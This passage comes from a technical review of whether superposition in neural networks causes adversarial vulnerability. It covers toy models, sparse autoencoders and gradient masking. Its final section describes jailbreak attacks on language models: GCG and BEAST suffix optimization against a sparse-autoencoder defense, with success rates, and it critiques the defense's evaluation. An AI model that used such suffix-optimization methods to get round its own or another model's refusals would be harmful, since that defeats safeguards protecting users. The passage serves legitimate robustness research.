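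Attackers beat k-WTA by estimating a smoothed gradient, which showed that adversarial examples existed within the perturbation limit but not what caused them. Overlapping features could be the cause, but the effect may instead come from many small pixel changes adding up, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, which doesn't require superposition.

### Experiments that control or measure superposition

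Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks that each stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often the features occurred. They estimated the number of features per dimension by dividing the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖², by the number of dimensions. Their main attack added a little noise to the input and took one gradient step, again limited to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. With the algebraic attack of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

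Resisting a one-step attack would be poor evidence of robustness on its own, but the algebraic attack, which doesn't use gradients, gives a similar trend. A bigger concern is that changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, since fewer active features leave fewer open ReLUs for an attacker to use.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making the toy networks more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training, on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, made the networks more robust and lowered their number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compare in detail, the adversarially trained one had half as much average interference between features. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements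 of overlapping directions are easier to attack than others.

The work of Stevinson and colleagues explains why the arrangement matters. Their synthetic task gives the network several pieces of evidence for each class and asks which class has the largest total. The network squeezes the input through a linear map $W_e$ into a few dimensions, and then scores each class along a direction of its own. If $w_s$ is the direction of the right class and $w_t$ that of the attacker's target, the best ℓ2 perturbation satisfies

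$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

In the trained networks, the evidence for any other class $c$ enters along roughly the direction $w_c$, so the attacker changes it in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. This is zero when the class directions are perpendicular, so the attacker has to change the evidence for $s$ and $t$, but when the directions overlap, changing the evidence for other classes also helps. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those this formula predicts.

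They then varied the number of classes per dimension. Robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.2 was:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which class had the largest total, which a designer can check in a synthetic task but not in photographs. Robust accuracy in this case is still below 100%, presumably because it also counts ordinary mistakes.

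Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, but say they haven't shown that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues add that the control with no successful attacks changes the width of the layer relative to the number of classes. The control doesn't show how to defend a network of fixed width that keeps more features than it has dimensions. Such a defense would need a perpendicular direction for each feature, which is impossible, so the network must either grow or give up features.

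Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They compared each attack's effect on the classes not involved in it with the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The geometry of the last layer therefore predicts much about an attack's effects when overlap is high.

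Separating the class directions made the synthetic network more robust, but doing so at the end of a real network did not. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised clean accuracy from 58.7% to 89.3%, but Shi and colleagues describe the adversarial robustness in these experiments as low and roughly flat. Perhaps the remaining overlap was enough for the attacker, or the weakness lay in earlier layers, where the experiments did not control superposition.

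Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study earlier layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a much larger set of learned directions, using only a few of them at a time. The coefficients on those directions are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a feature of the network. In ResNet-18 image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders with a fixed number of active latents rebuilt the activations more accurately when the classifier had been adversarially trained. They take this as a sign of less superposition and write that they can't think of another explanation.

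Another possibility is that adversarial training might teach a classifier to ignore fine detail, making its activations simpler and easier to reconstruct even if the directions overlapped as much as before. They also report that PGD raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD increase is consistent with an attack that slightly changes many features at once, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures may also need more latents for any unusual input.

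Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders differently and got a less tidy answer. They compute each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, which correlated at 0.94 with the known value in toy networks.

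In their experiments with several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training sometimes raised this number while improving robustness. The number tended to rise on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, and to fall on harder tasks or in smaller networks. These results contradict the prediction that robust networks must have fewer features per neuron, which would follow if superposition caused vulnerability in any simple way. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference matters, because F counts features without measuring the angles between them, and a network might store more features in an arrangement that is less vulnerable to attack.

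Both measurements also depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's real features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. They conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether it is necessary.

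### Robustness from features with a single meaning

Some researchers have tried to gain robustness from monosemantic features, meaning units that each respond to one recognizable thing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared three sets of features from a ResNet-18 trained without labels. One came from standard training, another from training that forbids negative outputs and so produces sparser features, and the third from a sparse autoencoder attached to the standard network. They froze the features and trained a linear classifier on each set, using ImageNet-100, a subset of the ImageNet photographs with 100 classes:

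| Features | Correct training labels | 90% of training labels scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative training | 66.7% | 48.1% |

Monosemantic features did much better with scrambled labels and only very slightly worse with correct ones. Both kinds also did better when the test pictures contained random noise, and non-negative fine-tuning helped when there were few training pictures.

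The main experiments include no adversarial attack, so they don't show robustness in the sense used for the sparse defenses. Resistance to random noise is a poor guide to adversarial robustness. The speech network with one sparse-inference layer lost almost no accuracy to random noise, but a PGD attack with the same perturbation limit defeated it.

Zhang and colleagues' theory also concerns average conditions. They prove that a feature storing x₁ − x₂ separates two classes better than one storing x₁ alone when the labels are clean. The feature storing x₁ alone does at least as well once a quarter or more of the labels are wrong. Neither result involves an attacker who picks the worst input. They also score a feature as monosemantic when the pictures that activate it mostly belong to one class, and a unit can pass that test even if its direction overlaps with those of other units.

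Their autoencoder computes its code as

$$z = \mathrm{topK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(f(x) - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),$$

where f(x) is the network's output, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the matrix of encoder weights, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The topK function is exactly the k-WTA rule. The linear classifier reads z directly, so its scores jump whenever one latent displaces another. Anyone who tests such a classifier with PGD alone risks repeating the original k-WTA evaluation.

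### A sparse autoencoder inside a language model

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, put sparse autoencoders into language models as a defense against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful text it would normally refuse to write. It appears to be the only published defense so far that routes a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder and tests it with white-box attacks. At one layer, the defense replaces the activation vector h with its reconstruction:

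$$\hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

All later layers compute from ĥ. The model's weights stay the same, and other researchers had already trained the autoencoders for interpretability.

The attacker may append 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacements for these tokens, tries a sample of them on the model and keeps the best. Saiyed and colleagues ran it for 500 steps against six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using about 218 requests per model. The autoencoder lowered the median success rate from 55.0% to 19.05%. For BEAST, which searches without gradients, the median fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

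The attacks were partly adaptive because, according to the description of the method, GCG computed its gradients through the autoencoder. However, the caption of one chart describes the same medians as transfer results, which leaves some doubt about what they measure. The attacks themselves were standard, with standard settings, and nobody redesigned them for this defense as Tramèr and colleagues did for k-WTA.

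Full access to gradients doesn't rule out gradient masking, although Saiyed and colleagues argue that it does. Attackers had full access to k-WTA's misleading gradients too. In their own measurements on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, GCG's final loss was 31% higher with the autoencoder, and successive gradients became much more alike, which Saiyed and colleagues interpret as stagnation. BEAST's weaker results are better evidence against masking because BEAST doesn't use gradients, but it was also the weaker attack on the undefended models.

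On 50 requests, Saiyed and colleagues compared suffixes optimized for 500 steps with suffixes optimized for 1,500. Suffixes built against the defended LLaMA model and tried on the undefended one succeeded 24% of the time after 500 steps and 64% after 1,500, so the attack evidently had not converged at 500. They nevertheless conclude that longer optimization doesn't easily get around the defense, because suffixes built against the undefended model didn't become more effective on the defended one. But that comparison tests an attacker who ignores the autoencoder. It doesn't include the more important figure, which is how often 1,500-step suffixes succeed on the defended model they were built for.

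The same problem affects their evidence that sparsity itself is responsible. They varied the average number of active latents in an autoencoder with about 16,000 of them, inserted into the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested only transferred suffixes:

| Active latents | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on undefended model, tried on defended | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
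| Built on defended model, tried on undefended | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

Without the autoencoder, suffixes built on this model succeeded 77.3% of the time. The first row of results shows that sparsity clearly helps, but only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. We would expect the same of any rule that deletes small activations, including the ones that failed. A parallel test on LLaMA used top-k autoencoders, which apply the k-WTA rule, and again reported only transferred attacks.

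On ready-made jailbreak prompts, which are not optimized against the model, the benefit depended on which automatic classifier judged the answers. With the autoencoder, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. The defense can also do harm. Harmful requests with no suffix succeeded 12.2% of the time with the autoencoder at an early layer of the Gemma model, and 23.9% of the time with it at a late layer of the LLaMA model.

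Even if these gains held up against better attacks, they wouldn't show that less superposition makes a model more robust. The Gemma model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the autoencoder's 16,000 directions have to overlap. The autoencoder separates them in its code, then adds the active ones into one vector of 3,584 numbers, which the later layers process with the same weights as before. The defense limits how many directions can be active at once, but they overlap as much as they did without it.
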